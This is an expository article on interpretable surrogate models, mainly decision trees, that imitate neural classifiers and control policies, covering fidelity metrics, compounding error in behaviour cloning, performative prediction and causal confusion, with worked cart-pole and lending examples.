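# Interpretable surrogates for sequential decision-making policies and for supervised models

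## What a surrogate is, and what changes when the model it imitates takes actions

An interpretable surrogate is a simple, readable model fitted to reproduce the outputs of an opaque one, which papers call the teacher, the expert, the oracle or the black box. The teacher is usually a neural network, whose output depends on thousands or billions of numerical weights, too many for a person to follow. The surrogate is typically a short list of rules or a small decision tree, which a person can read from start to finish. *Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) traces the practice to the end of the 1980s, when Gallant presented a routine for extracting logical rules from a simple network.

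Much of the early work concerned classifiers, which sort separate cases into categories. Researchers have since fitted surrogates to policies, which are rules that map what an agent observes to an action. The agent might be a robot or a program that plays a video game. A tree can copy a policy as well as a classifier, since both turn an input into an output. But unlike a classifier's output, a policy's action helps determine the next input, so putting a surrogate in control changes the inputs on which it has to be accurate.

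### A surrogate for a classifier

In *Using Neural Network Rule Extraction and Decision Tables for Credit-Risk Evaluation*, Baesens, Setiono and colleagues (2003) used rules extracted from neural networks to assess credit risk. As a simpler example, suppose a bank has a network that takes thirty facts about an applicant and outputs "approve" or "refuse". An analyst runs 10,000 past applications through it and records each output. She then fits a decision tree to the applications, using the network's outputs as labels and ignoring how the loans turned out. The fitting algorithm picks the yes-or-no test that best separates approvals from refusals, splits the applications by that test, and repeats this within each part until the tree reaches a size limit.

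The resulting tree might have three tests. For an applicant who missed a payment in the past year, it outputs "refuse" if debts exceed 40% of income and "approve" otherwise. For everyone else, it outputs "approve" if income is above 20,000 and "refuse" if not. Anyone can trace an application through the tree. If its outputs nearly always match the network's, the analyst has a short description of which applicants the network turns down, though not of the calculation inside the network.

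This tree is a global surrogate, one readable model for all inputs. A well-known early example is TREPAN (Craven and Shavlik, *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*), which grows a tree by querying a network on its training examples and on new examples that the algorithm generates. A local surrogate covers only the neighbourhood of one input. LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*) makes many altered copies of the input, records the teacher's output for each, and fits a simple linear model to these results, giving the closest copies the most weight.

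Ribeiro and colleagues point out that local fidelity does not imply global fidelity. A feature that matters a great deal for one applicant may hardly matter across the whole population. A local surrogate can therefore help to explain a single action, but it is not enough to replace a policy, because a replacement needs an output for every situation it meets.

### Four criteria and the assumption behind them

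In *Survey and Critique of Techniques for Extracting Rules from Trained Artificial Neural Networks*, Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) proposed judging extracted rules by their fidelity, accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility. Nine years later, Zhou still called these four criteria the prevailing framework in the field.

Fidelity is agreement with the teacher, and accuracy is agreement with the truth. Write *g* for the surrogate, *f* for the teacher and *h* for the correct answer, and take a fixed test set of *n* cases, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, that nobody used in fitting the surrogate. Then

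$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[g(x_i)=f(x_i)], \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[g(x_i)=h(x_i)]$$

where **1**[·] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. If the bank's tree matches the network on 940 of 1,000 held-out applications, its fidelity is 94%. If its output fits what the borrower went on to do in 850 of them, its accuracy is 85%.

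A surrogate's fidelity to the network can be higher or lower than its accuracy. On a set of heart-disease records, Craven and Shavlik found that TREPAN's trees matched the network on 94.1% of test cases and gave the correct diagnosis on 81.8%, against 84.5% for the network itself. On a set of DNA sequences, fidelity was 85.7% and accuracy 87.6%, so the trees were correct more often than they matched the network. This can happen because, when the network misclassifies a case in a two-class problem, the surrogate must either repeat the mistake or give the correct answer. Zhou observes that a surrogate with perfect fidelity would have exactly the network's accuracy.

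The heart-disease records also show why a teacher can be useful even when labelled data are available. C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns a tree directly from the data, reached only 71.0% accuracy there. Most of TREPAN's gain over C4.5 probably came from the network's labels and the freedom to request more of them. TREPAN also uses a richer kind of test than C4.5, but another algorithm with the same kind of test, trained directly on the data, reached only 74.6%.

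Extracted rules are consistent if different training sessions produce rules that classify the test cases the same way. Comprehensibility is the hardest of the four to measure. Zhou writes that it is usually measured by counting the rules and the conditions in each rule. Craven and Shavlik concede that it is difficult to measure, and they count a tree's internal nodes (its tests) and the symbols in those tests as a stand-in. They limited their trees to 15 internal nodes.

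People care about all these scores mainly as predictions. The bank cares about 94% fidelity on old applications because it expects about 94% on new ones. This expectation assumes that the test cases are independent draws from the same distribution as future cases (abbreviated "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed) and that the model does not influence that distribution. Ordinary sampling theory then applies, and a score of 94% on 1,000 cases estimates the long-run rate to within about 1.5 percentage points at 95% confidence.

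Real lending only approximates this. A recession changes who applies, and over the years applicants learn what a bank tends to refuse. But if the bank replaced the network with the tree tomorrow, the same people would apply that day. A wrong output would lead to one bad loan or one lost customer, and it would not make the next application harder to judge.

### Cart-pole as a Markov decision process

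Cart-pole is a small control problem that researchers have used since the 1980s to test learning algorithms. A pole is attached by a free hinge to a cart on a track, and the task is to keep the pole from falling by pushing the cart left or right. In the common software version, described in the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* documentation, each run, or episode, starts with the cart near the centre and the pole almost upright, with small random offsets. At each time step, the controller pushes the cart once with a fixed force and receives one point of reward. The episode ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps (200 in an older version).

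The standard mathematical description of such a problem is a Markov decision process, or MDP. *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2026) defines an MDP by its states, its actions, a reward function, a transition function and a distribution over starting states. In cart-pole, a *state* is four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The *actions* are the two pushes. The *transition function*, P(s′ | s, a), gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The *reward* is the one point per step.

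"Markov" means that the current state and action are enough to predict the next state, without the earlier history. The state therefore includes the two velocities, because positions alone would not show whether a leaning pole was rising or falling.

A *policy*, written π, assigns an action π(s) to each state, and a decision tree can serve as one. Each internal node compares one of the state's numbers with a threshold, and each leaf specifies an action. A one-test tree for cart-pole might push right whenever the pole is rotating to the right, and left otherwise. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) trained a neural network on a variant in which the cart also had to travel to the right, and the network earned the maximum reward of 200. They then fitted trees to the network, and one with a single test and two leaves also earned 200.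 This result illustrates what a readable policy looks like, but it is weak evidence that trees this small would work elsewhere, because cart-pole is an easy problem.

The *horizon* T is the number of steps in an episode, and the *return* is the total reward a policy collects over those steps. In cart-pole, the return is the number of steps before the episode ends. Some definitions, including that of Kohler and colleagues, discount later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is between 0 and 1.

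Two further quantities describe what a policy can expect from a given point onwards. The *value* of a state is the expected return from that state if the policy chooses every action from then on. The *Q-value* of an action in a state is the expected return if the agent takes that action once and follows the policy afterwards. For a finite horizon without discounting, Bastani and colleagues define them together:

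$$Q_t^{\pi}(s,a) = R(s) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}^{\pi}(s'), \qquad V_t^{\pi}(s) = Q_t^{\pi}(s,\pi(s))$$

Here R(s) is the reward in state s. The value at step T is zero because no reward remains, so one can compute the earlier values by working backwards from T one step at a time.

Suppose 100 steps remain and the pole leans right, close to the limit. A push to the right brings the cart back under the pole, and a competent policy then keeps the pole balanced until the end, so the Q-value of that push is about 100. A push to the left tips the pole over, so its Q-value is 1 or 2. When the pole is upright and still, a competent policy can recover from either push, so the two Q-values are the same.

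In an MDP, Q-values must partly replace the correct answers used to evaluate a classifier. A loan is eventually repaid or not, but an MDP has no record of the correct action at each step. In *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?*, Bewley (2020) points out that accuracy, one of the 1995 criteria, therefore has no unambiguous meaning in an MDP, and that the nearest equivalent is the expected value the surrogate achieves when it is in control. Some differences between a surrogate's actions and its teacher's have no effect on that value, while others ruin the rest of the episode.

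### The state distribution depends on the policy

The independence assumption fails for a different reason, which has to do with how often a policy visits each state. Let dₜ(s) be the probability that the agent is in state s at step t while policy π is in control. Bastani and colleagues compute it from the step before:

$$d_t^{\pi}(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s \mid s', \pi(s'))\; d_{t-1}^{\pi}(s')$$

To reach s, the agent must have been in some state s′ one step earlier and taken an action there that led to s. The sum covers all the ways this can happen. The transition probability depends on the policy, so a different policy generally produces a different distribution, even if the environment's dynamics and the starting point are the same. The average of dₜ over the T steps is the policy's *state distribution*.

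A simpler version of cart-pole, with only two states, illustrates the size of the effect. At each step, a balanced pole tilts with probability 0.1 whatever the action. The correct push returns a tilted pole to balance, and the wrong push leaves it tilted. Two policies start with the pole balanced and differ only when it is tilted, when one always makes the correct push and the other always makes the wrong one. After ten steps, the equation gives a 9% chance of a tilted pole under the correct policy and a chance of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, under the wrong one. A test set recorded under the correct policy would therefore contain few examples of the tilted state, where the wrong policy soon spends most of its time.

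Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that when a model learns to imitate a policy, its outputs affect its later inputs, which violates the i.i.d. assumption behind most statistical learning methods. They add that when the transition function is unknown or complicated, we cannot calculate a policy's state distribution from the equation and can sample from it only by running the policy. An analyst can score a loan tree on a file of old applications, but a file of states the teacher visited may not contain the states a surrogate will reach.

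The classifier's formula is still easy to apply to a policy. For a policy with a fixed set of actions, *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) defines fidelity as the share of test-set states on which the tree and its teacher choose the same action. The calculation is sound, but what the result predicts depends on which policy was in control when the states were collected.

| | Classifier of separate cases | Policy in an MDP |
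|---|---|---|
| **Source of inputs** | A distribution that the model does not influence | A starting state, then transitions that depend on the policy's own actions |
| **Meaning of a correct output** | It matches a known answer, such as whether the borrower repaid | No answer is on record; Q-values rank the actions |
| **Effect of one error** | One wrong output; the next case is unaffected | Possibly lost reward, and different later states, where further errors may be likelier (compounding error) |
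| **What a test set represents** | Future cases, if the distribution stays the same | The states that one particular policy visits |

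## How a surrogate's mistakes change its later inputs

Suppose an analyst records a network balancing the cart-pole for 10,000 steps and fits a small tree to the recorded states and pushes. This is *behaviour cloning*, which uses supervised learning to fit a policy to a teacher's actions in the states the teacher visited. The network balances the pole well, so the pole leans by less than, say, two degrees in almost every recorded state. The fitting algorithm therefore places the tree's thresholds within that narrow range.

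Once the tree takes control, it pushes left in a familiar state close to one of its thresholds, where the network would have pushed right. One wrong push does little damage, but it leaves the pole at three degrees and still falling, a state the network seldom reached. The tree still outputs an action, since every state belongs to some leaf, but hardly any recorded examples influenced that leaf's action at three degrees. If the second push is also wrong, the pole reaches five degrees, where the analyst has no recordings. A few steps later the pole passes twelve degrees and the episode ends.

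*Covariate shift* is a difference between the inputs used to fit a model and the inputs it receives in use. An outside event such as a recession can cause it for a loan model, but a surrogate for a sequential policy causes it through its own mistakes, which change its later inputs. The result is *compounding error*, in which each mistake makes further mistakes more likely. A more skilful teacher can make this worse, because it rarely reaches bad states and so provides few examples of how to recover from them.

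The theory describes the worst case, which need not occur. A tree that always pushes the cart towards the side the pole is falling towards may work as well when the pole leans five degrees as when it leans one. The two-leaf tree that Bastani and colleagues fitted to their cart-pole network earned the maximum reward.

### The quadratic bound

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) derived a limit on how much a surrogate's mistakes can lower its return, which Ross and colleagues later restated. Here π* is the teacher, π is the surrogate, and J is a policy's expected return over T steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The probability that the two policies choose different actions in the state the teacher reaches at step t is εₜ, and ε is the average of εₜ over the episode. The *teacher-state fidelity*, 1 − ε, is the share of states visited by the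 teacher on which the surrogate and teacher agree.

Imagine running both policies from the same starting state and with the same random events. As long as they agree, they pass through exactly the same states. The first disagreement can therefore come at step t only if the surrogate disagrees with the teacher in the state that the teacher has reached at step t, which has probability εₜ. From then on, the surrogate may lose up to one point at each of the T − t + 1 remaining steps, counting step t itself. Adding up over the episode gives

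$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t \;=\; T^2\varepsilon$$

With T independent predictions, each error costs at most one point and has no consequences, so the expected loss is at most Tε.

Take ε = 0.01 and T = 100, and count every action that differs from the teacher's as a loss of one point. A classifier that judges 100 separate cases makes one error on average. Now suppose that a policy's first error puts the system in a region where every later action is wrong. The action at step t is then correct only if all t actions so far have been correct, which has probability 0.99ᵗ. The expected number of wrong actions is

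$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(1-0.99^{t}\right) \approx 37$$

The bound gives 100 mistakes, which is uninformative because a 100-step episode cannot contain more. The bound is loose for two reasons. First, the derivation counts 100 mistakes no matter when the first error occurs, but a first error at step 60 can affect only 41 steps. Correcting this lowers the bound to 50.5. Second, the derivation counts the full 1% risk of a first error at every step, even though a surrogate can make its first error only once. The chance that the first error comes at step 60 is 0.99⁵⁹ × 0.01, or about 0.55%. Both corrections together lower the bound to 37.

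A different pattern of errors does produce exactly 100 mistakes. A surrogate could always err at step 1 but agree with the teacher in each of the other 99 states on the teacher's path. Its error rate on the teacher's states is also 1%, but if it never gets back to that path, all 100 of its actions are wrong. A fidelity score of 99% is therefore compatible with both one mistake per episode and a hundred. Ross and colleagues cite an imitation problem in which the loss reaches T²ε whenever the teacher's own loss is zero. They also cite a milder example by Kääriäinen, who studied the prediction of sequences in which each output becomes the next input. His formula for the expected number of mistakes matches the case in which a second error cancels the first, and it gives about 29 for the same ε and T.

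In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) separate the two factors of T, which have different origins. Up to a constant, they write the bound as RTε, where R is the largest total reward possible in an episode. The remaining T is the number of steps at which a first error can occur, and R is the most reward the surrogate can lose after it. The bound therefore grows quadratically in cart-pole, where R equals T, and linearly in a maze whose only reward is a single point at the exit, where R is 1. They note that processes with only three states are enough to make the bound tight. They also show that a different training loss can achieve linear growth even when R equals T, provided that the permitted class of models contains the teacher, which a class of small trees usually does not.

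### Recoverability

The quadratic bound assumes that a single error can ruin everything after it. Often it cannot: a wrong push to an upright, still pole costs nothing if a competent controller then takes over. Ross and colleagues measure this with a quantity u, the most that one wrong action can cost if the teacher then takes over for the rest of the episode. In terms of the teacher's Q-values,

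$$u = \max_{t,\,s,\,a}\left[\,Q_t^{\pi^*}(s,\pi^*(s)) - Q_t^{\pi^*}(s,a)\,\right]$$

where the maximum covers all actions and all states that the surrogate can reach. Foster and colleagues take the maximum over every state and call the result the recoverability parameter.

The loss then has a different limit. Consider a series of hybrid policies, in which the surrogate controls the first k steps and the teacher controls the rest. With k = 0 this is the teacher, and with k = T it is the surrogate. Raising k from t − 1 to t changes a single action, the one at step t, in a state that the surrogate has reached and with the teacher in control afterwards. That change costs at most u, and it costs nothing if the two policies agree. Adding up all T changes gives

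$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) \;\le\; u\,T\,\hat{\varepsilon}$$

Here ε̂ is the rate of disagreement on the states the surrogate visits, so 1 − ε̂ is the *surrogate-state fidelity*. If u stays constant as episodes get longer, the loss grows only linearly.

According to Ross and colleagues, u is a constant if the teacher returns, within a few steps of a mistake, to states it would have visited anyway. It is also a constant if the effect of the system's past state decays exponentially under the teacher's control. In the worst case, u is proportional to T, and the bound is again quadratic in T. Both cases occur in cart-pole, where u is large for a surrogate that lets the pole get close to its limit and small for one that keeps it near upright.

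Substituting ε for ε̂ in this bound can understate the loss. In the two-state version of cart-pole, a balanced pole tilts with probability 0.1 at each step. A wrong push leaves a tilted pole tilted for one more step, and the teacher can then right it, so u is only 1 if each step with a balanced pole earns a point. A surrogate that is always wrong when the pole is tilted still has a teacher-state fidelity of about 91%, because only about 9% of the teacher's states are tilted. Putting that 9% error rate into the formula would give a maximum loss of about 9 points in 100 steps. The surrogate actually loses about 81 points, because it never rights the pole and so spends about 90 of the 100 steps with it tilted, against 9 for the teacher. A recoverable system therefore helps most when the surrogate has also learned how to act in the states it reaches, which is the aim of DAgger, the training algorithm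 that Ross and colleagues propose.

Behaviour cloning alone is safe in a stricter kind of self-correcting system, one that returns to familiar states whatever the surrogate does in the meantime, just as a ball nudged away from the bottom of a bowl rolls back. If each error spoils at most five steps before the system returns to a familiar state, the expected number of wrong actions is at most 5Tε. The table compares this case with the others for an error rate of 0.1% on familiar states.

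| Steps T | Independent predictions | Each error spoils at most five steps | First error spoils all later steps | Bound T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | at most 0.5 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | at most 1 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 400 | 0.4 | at most 2 | 70.5 | 160 |

Each doubling of the horizon doubles the loss in the self-correcting system and nearly quadruples it in the system that never recovers.

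### Exponential growth when actions are continuous

These bounds all count disagreements, which makes sense when there are two pushes to choose from. But a robot arm's action is a list of real numbers, and a surrogate whose force is always off by a thousandth disagrees with its teacher at every step. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, illustrate this with functions on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope never exceeds 1. From n exact samples, a learner can reproduce any such function to within an error of about 1/n. But in the worst case, its output is expected to be inexact on 100% of points, so ε is 1 and the bound T²ε is useless.

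With continuous actions, one has to measure the size of the surrogate's deviation from the teacher instead of counting errors. The deviation is tiny but nearly always present, and the feedback between policy and system can multiply it at every step. With discrete actions, the surrogate stays exactly on the teacher's path until its first error, and afterwards the loss cannot exceed one point per step.

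Simchowitz and colleagues prove that this can happen even under conditions that look favourable. The teacher and the dynamics are deterministic and smooth, so small changes in the state have gradual effects. The system is also exponentially stable, both with no control input and with the teacher in control, which means that the effect of a small disturbance shrinks exponentially with time. The learner does not know the dynamics and has only recordings of the teacher. Its policy must be a smooth function of the current state, plus at most random noise whose distribution does not depend on the state. For some problems that meet these conditions, the error in use is at least a constant times 1.05ᵀ times the error achievable on the teacher's states, up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. When T is 100, 1.05ᵀ is about 130.

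The proof uses two systems that a learner cannot tell apart. Each has a two-dimensional state, and the recordings contain movement in only one of the two directions, where the systems and their teachers behave identically. In the other direction, the surrogate applies a correction of *a* times the deviation, and the recordings do not determine *a*. For one choice of constants, each step multiplies a deviation in that direction by 1.5 + *a* in the first system and by *a* − 0.875 in the second. The first teacher uses *a* = −1.5 and the second uses *a* = 0.875. Each teacher's value cancels the deviation in one step in its own system but would more than double its size in the other. The two multipliers always differ by 2.375, so for any *a*, at least one of them has a size of 1.1875 or more. At that rate, a deviation of 0.001 grows to about 0.17 in 30 steps.

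Both systems are stable without control, so a policy that does nothing would be safe, but it would not imitate the teacher. Copying the teacher in the recorded direction removes the link between the two directions that kept the first system stable. Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a system of this kind and found that cloned policies did worse in use as training went on, even while their error on held-out teacher data fell. Random actions did better than all the learned policies in that comparison.

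The result is harsher if the system is unstable without control. The error can then double at every step, and the proof covers any policy, including those that are random, jump abruptly or depend on the past. However, the proof requires a minimum number of state dimensions, which grows with the logarithm of the horizon.

How far this applies to readable surrogates depends on their form. A short linear formula for the action is "simple" in the required sense. The output of a decision tree with a constant value in each leaf jumps at the tree's thresholds, so only the result for unstable systems applies to such a tree. The tree in effect rounds the action to one of a few values, and Simchowitz and colleagues point out that rounding makes exact agreement possible again but introduces its own error, which can also compound exponentially.

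These are constructed worst cases, and they do not show that exponential growth is common. Foster and colleagues cloned a policy for a simulated walking robot with continuous actions and varied the number of steps per episode. They scaled rewards so that longer episodes did not yield a higher total, and the reward gap between the clone and its teacher did not grow with the number of steps.

The proofs also suggest remedies, because one can try to change each assumption. A learner that knew the dynamics could consider only policies that keep the system stable. It can also help to use a policy that is not smooth or that depends on more than the current state. For example, in one system the state is a single number, and each step multiplies it by ρ or −ρ and then adds the action. The factor is the same at every step, but the learner does not know its sign. A policy that alternates between −ρ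 and +ρ times the current state brings the state to zero within two steps, because one of the two actions must cancel the multiplied state. Simchowitz and colleagues also found that errors compounded less on their hard example with diffusion policies, which generate an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, than with ordinary cloning.

Roboticists use a related method called action chunking, in which the policy outputs several actions at once and the robot executes them before observing the state again. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) that in a system that is stable without control, sufficiently long chunks keep the policy's error when it runs within a constant multiple of its error on the teacher's data, whatever the horizon. The policy does not react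 to new states during a chunk, so the system's own stability has time to shrink the deviation. Predicting several actions but executing only the first does not help. On a difficult simulated manipulation task, success rates rose sharply when the robot executed slightly longer chunks.

If the system is unstable without control, chunking fails and the teacher's data have to change. Simchowitz and colleagues show that ordinary cloning then works, with limited compounding of errors, if the teacher's states are spread widely enough. Zhang and colleagues obtain some of that spread by adding noise to the teacher's actions as the robot executes them, but recording the actions the teacher intended. The noise pushes the system off course in the directions in which errors would compound, so the recordings include the teacher's recoveries. Some recordings must be free of noise, because using only noisy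 ones leaves a lasting error. The method assumes smooth dynamics and a teacher that keeps the system stable, a condition that Zhang and colleagues compare to recoverability. On a simulated running robot, it performed about as well as methods that query the teacher repeatedly during training.

### Supervised models that change their own data

Supervised models can also create this kind of feedback. Suppose a bank uses a model's estimate of an applicant's default risk to set the interest rate. A high estimate leads to a high rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) opens with this example and defines a prediction as performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. The bank's model is an ordinary supervised model, but the distribution of its data depends on which model the bank uses.

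A prediction can make the predicted outcome more or less likely. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a video site that displays a clip prominently because its model predicts that a visitor will like it, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. By contrast, a forecast of light traffic on a road attracts drivers, which makes the traffic heavier. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) cites research documenting such effects in practice, including that the property site Zillow's price predictions influence what houses sell for.

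Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed data distribution of supervised learning with a map D(θ), the distribution that results from using the model with parameters θ. The quantity to minimise is then the *performative risk*,

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right]$$

where ℓ is the loss on one case. The parameters appear twice, once in the predictions and once in the data. The imitation objective of Ross and colleagues has the same form, with the surrogate's state distribution in place of D(θ). Behaviour cloning leaves out the second dependence and minimises the loss on the teacher's distribution.

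Perdomo and colleagues give an example that can be worked through with numbers. A feature x is +1 or −1, the model predicts a probability of ½ + θx, and the true probability is ½ + 0.2x + 0.2θx, so a fifth of the model's slope feeds back into the outcome. Before the model is used, the data have a slope of 0.2, so the best fit is θ = 0.2. For x = +1, this model predicts 70%, which is correct for the old data, but the true probability rises to 74% once the model is in use. Retraining on the new data gives θ = 0.24, then 0.248, and eventually settles at 0.25, where the predicted and true probabilities for x = +1 are both 75%.

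Perdomo and colleagues call such a point *performatively stable*, because retraining on the data the model produces returns the same model. But it is not the best model. Setting θ to one third predicts 83% when the true figure is about 77%, yet its average squared error is lower because it pushes the outcome closer to certainty, which makes the outcome easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe this as the difference between learning, or fitting the data as they are, and steering, or moving the data to where they are easier to fit.

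Retraining does not always converge. If the outcome is 0 whenever θ is at least ½ and 1 otherwise, the best fit alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the sensitivity of the data distribution to the model is less than γ/β, where γ measures how strongly the loss curves and β how fast its gradient can change. They tested this on credit records of 18,357 people, in a simulation where applicants could adjust three of ten features, such as their number of open credit lines, to lower their predicted risk. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly and failed to converge when they responded strongly. The records were real but the responses came from a formula, so the experiment illustrates the theorem but does not estimate how strongly real borrowers react.

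Even accuracy in use may be the wrong goal. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that accurate prediction is always possible, however the predictions influence the data, but that the resulting predictions are often undesirable. For example, a forecast that a borrower will default can prove accurate because it raises the interest rate until the borrower defaults.

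Perdomo and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy from reward, is a case of performative prediction, because the policy determines the distribution of states and actions. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the basic performative setting, in which the data shift after someone deploys a new model. The cases that follow are independent draws from the new distribution, so a fresh sample is enough to measure the model's error. A policy's inputs, however, shift within a single episode, from one action to the next, so errors can compound before anyone can retrain it.

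A fixed sample of applications is therefore a fair test of the loan tree while an analyst only reads the tree. It is no longer a fair test once the bank uses the same tree to set interest rates, because the tree's outputs then help determine who defaults.

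## When observations contain traces of the agent's own past actions

The cart-pole tree failed in states that its recordings hardly covered, but a surrogate can also be misled by the recordings themselves, because observations often contain a trace of the agent's previous action. A camera in a car may show the dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A drone measures its current speed, which depends on its last command, and a patient's record lists the drug already given. Because most agents repeat an action for many steps before changing it, a surrogate can predict the next action very well from the trace of the last one, without using any of the teacher's reasons.

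### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two imagined networks that learn to drive by behaviour cloning. One receives images of the windscreen and dashboard, and the other receives the same images with the dashboard masked. Both fit the recordings well, but only the second drives well, because the first brakes only when the dashboard's brake light is already on. *Causal confusion* is the usual name for this failure, in which a policy relies on features that correlate with the teacher's actions but do not cause them.

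Suppose a teacher drives for 1,000 steps and switches ten times between braking and not braking, and a light shows whether it braked on the previous step. A tree with one test, "brake if the light is on", reproduces 990 of the actions. Its teacher-state fidelity is 99%, and it will be about as high on held-out drives. But its ten errors are exactly the steps where the teacher had a reason to change its action, and if the tree controls a moving car with the light off, it never brakes.

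Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, call this common form of causal confusion the copycat problem. They expect it when the teacher's successive actions are strongly correlated and the previous action is easy to recover from the observations. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) notes that policies commonly learn to recover that action from a series of past observations, so the problem can arise even when the action is not supplied as an input.

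### What happened when the previous action was visible

To test the effect, de Haan and colleagues recorded trained teachers on two control tasks and three Atari games, then cloned each teacher twice with identical networks. One clone also received the teacher's previous action, as an extra number in the state for the control tasks and as a symbol drawn on the screen for the games. The other clone received random noise in place of that number in the control tasks and the unaltered screen in the games.

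All the clones reached near-zero error on held-out recordings. When they acted in the environment, clones that were not given the previous action approached the teacher's return as the number of recordings grew, while clones that were given it needed many more recordings to do as well, or never did. In Pong, adding the previous action to the input lowered the error on held-out recordings but also lowered the return.

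The experimenters planted the misleading feature, so these results show that the effect is possible but not how often it arises naturally. For evidence about natural cases, they cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, which compared two policies that were identical except that one also received the car's past positions.

| | With past positions | Without |
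|---|---|---|
| Held-out perplexity (lower means better prediction) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

Wen and colleagues measured the copying directly. They cloned policies for six simulated robots from pairs of successive observations, then trained a small network to predict each action from the nine before it. The clone's actions were easier to predict than the teacher's on all six robots, and for a one-legged hopping robot the prediction error was about an eighth as large. Clones that were more predictable relative to their teachers tended to earn lower rewards, and some clones of a running robot never started to move.

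### Why held-out recordings do not expose the error

A surrogate for a classifier can pick up a spurious feature too. Suppose the bank's network refuses applicants with high debts, and these applicants happen to use the paper form more often than the website. A tree that tests for the paper form will match the network fairly well on held-out applications. Because the tree's outputs don't affect which form people fill in, the match will last until something outside the model changes, such as the bank withdrawing the form.

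In the car, the light predicts braking because the teacher, once it has a reason to brake, brakes for several steps in a row. When the tree takes control, the light shows the tree's last action instead. It still predicts perfectly what the tree will do next, but it is no longer related to whether braking is right. A larger test set of the teacher's drives cannot reveal this, because the light reflects the teacher's actions in all of them.

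### Whether the fault is causal

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, dispute the causal diagnosis. Strictly, a confounder is an unobserved factor that influences both the inputs and the action, but the clone in de Haan and colleagues' experiments could observe everything relevant. With unlimited recordings that cover every state, and a model class that contains the teacher's policy, cloning would recover that policy and the clone would ignore the light. Spencer and colleagues therefore regard the failure as covariate shift, which becomes severe when data are limited or no permitted model matches the teacher. They repeated some experiments in which cloning had done badly, including those of de Haan and colleagues, with stronger optimisation and different model classes, and got reasonable results.

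This is a good reason to doubt that the effect is inevitable for large networks. The reason is weaker for readable surrogates, because a small tree can seldom represent the teacher's policy exactly, and a test of the last action is often the most accurate single test available.

In other cases, a real cause of the teacher's actions is hidden from the surrogate. This can happen when an analyst gives the surrogate a few named features while the teacher uses a whole image. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies a game with five levers, one of which is correct for the whole episode. The teacher can see which lever is correct, but the surrogate gets only unreliable feedback after each pull.

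Suppose the teacher pulls the correct lever 90% of the time and the feedback is right 80% of the time. The surrogate pulls lever 3 at random and gets negative feedback, which should lower the probability that lever 3 is correct from 20% to about 6%. In the recordings, however, the teacher was 36 times as likely to pull lever 3 when it was correct as when any other given lever was. A surrogate that applies this pattern to its own random pull instead raises the probability to 69%. If it pulls lever 3 again and gets negative feedback again, the probability rises to 95%.

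In the simulations where cloning failed, the surrogate kept pulling the first lever it had pulled and succeeded in one episode in five, even after 2,000 steps of feedback. Methods that train on the surrogate's own pulls avoided this failure because they do not treat those pulls as evidence of what the teacher could see.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work confirms that copying still occurs, though not in every kind of policy. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, compared how well the previous action predicts the next one in a policy's runs and in the teacher's runs. Policies trained by ordinary regression depended on the previous action more than the teacher did. Diffusion policies had the opposite fault, in that their dependence was 10 to 100 times weaker than the teacher's. Training them to predict past actions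 as well as future ones improved their success rates, but *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) found that this does not always work.

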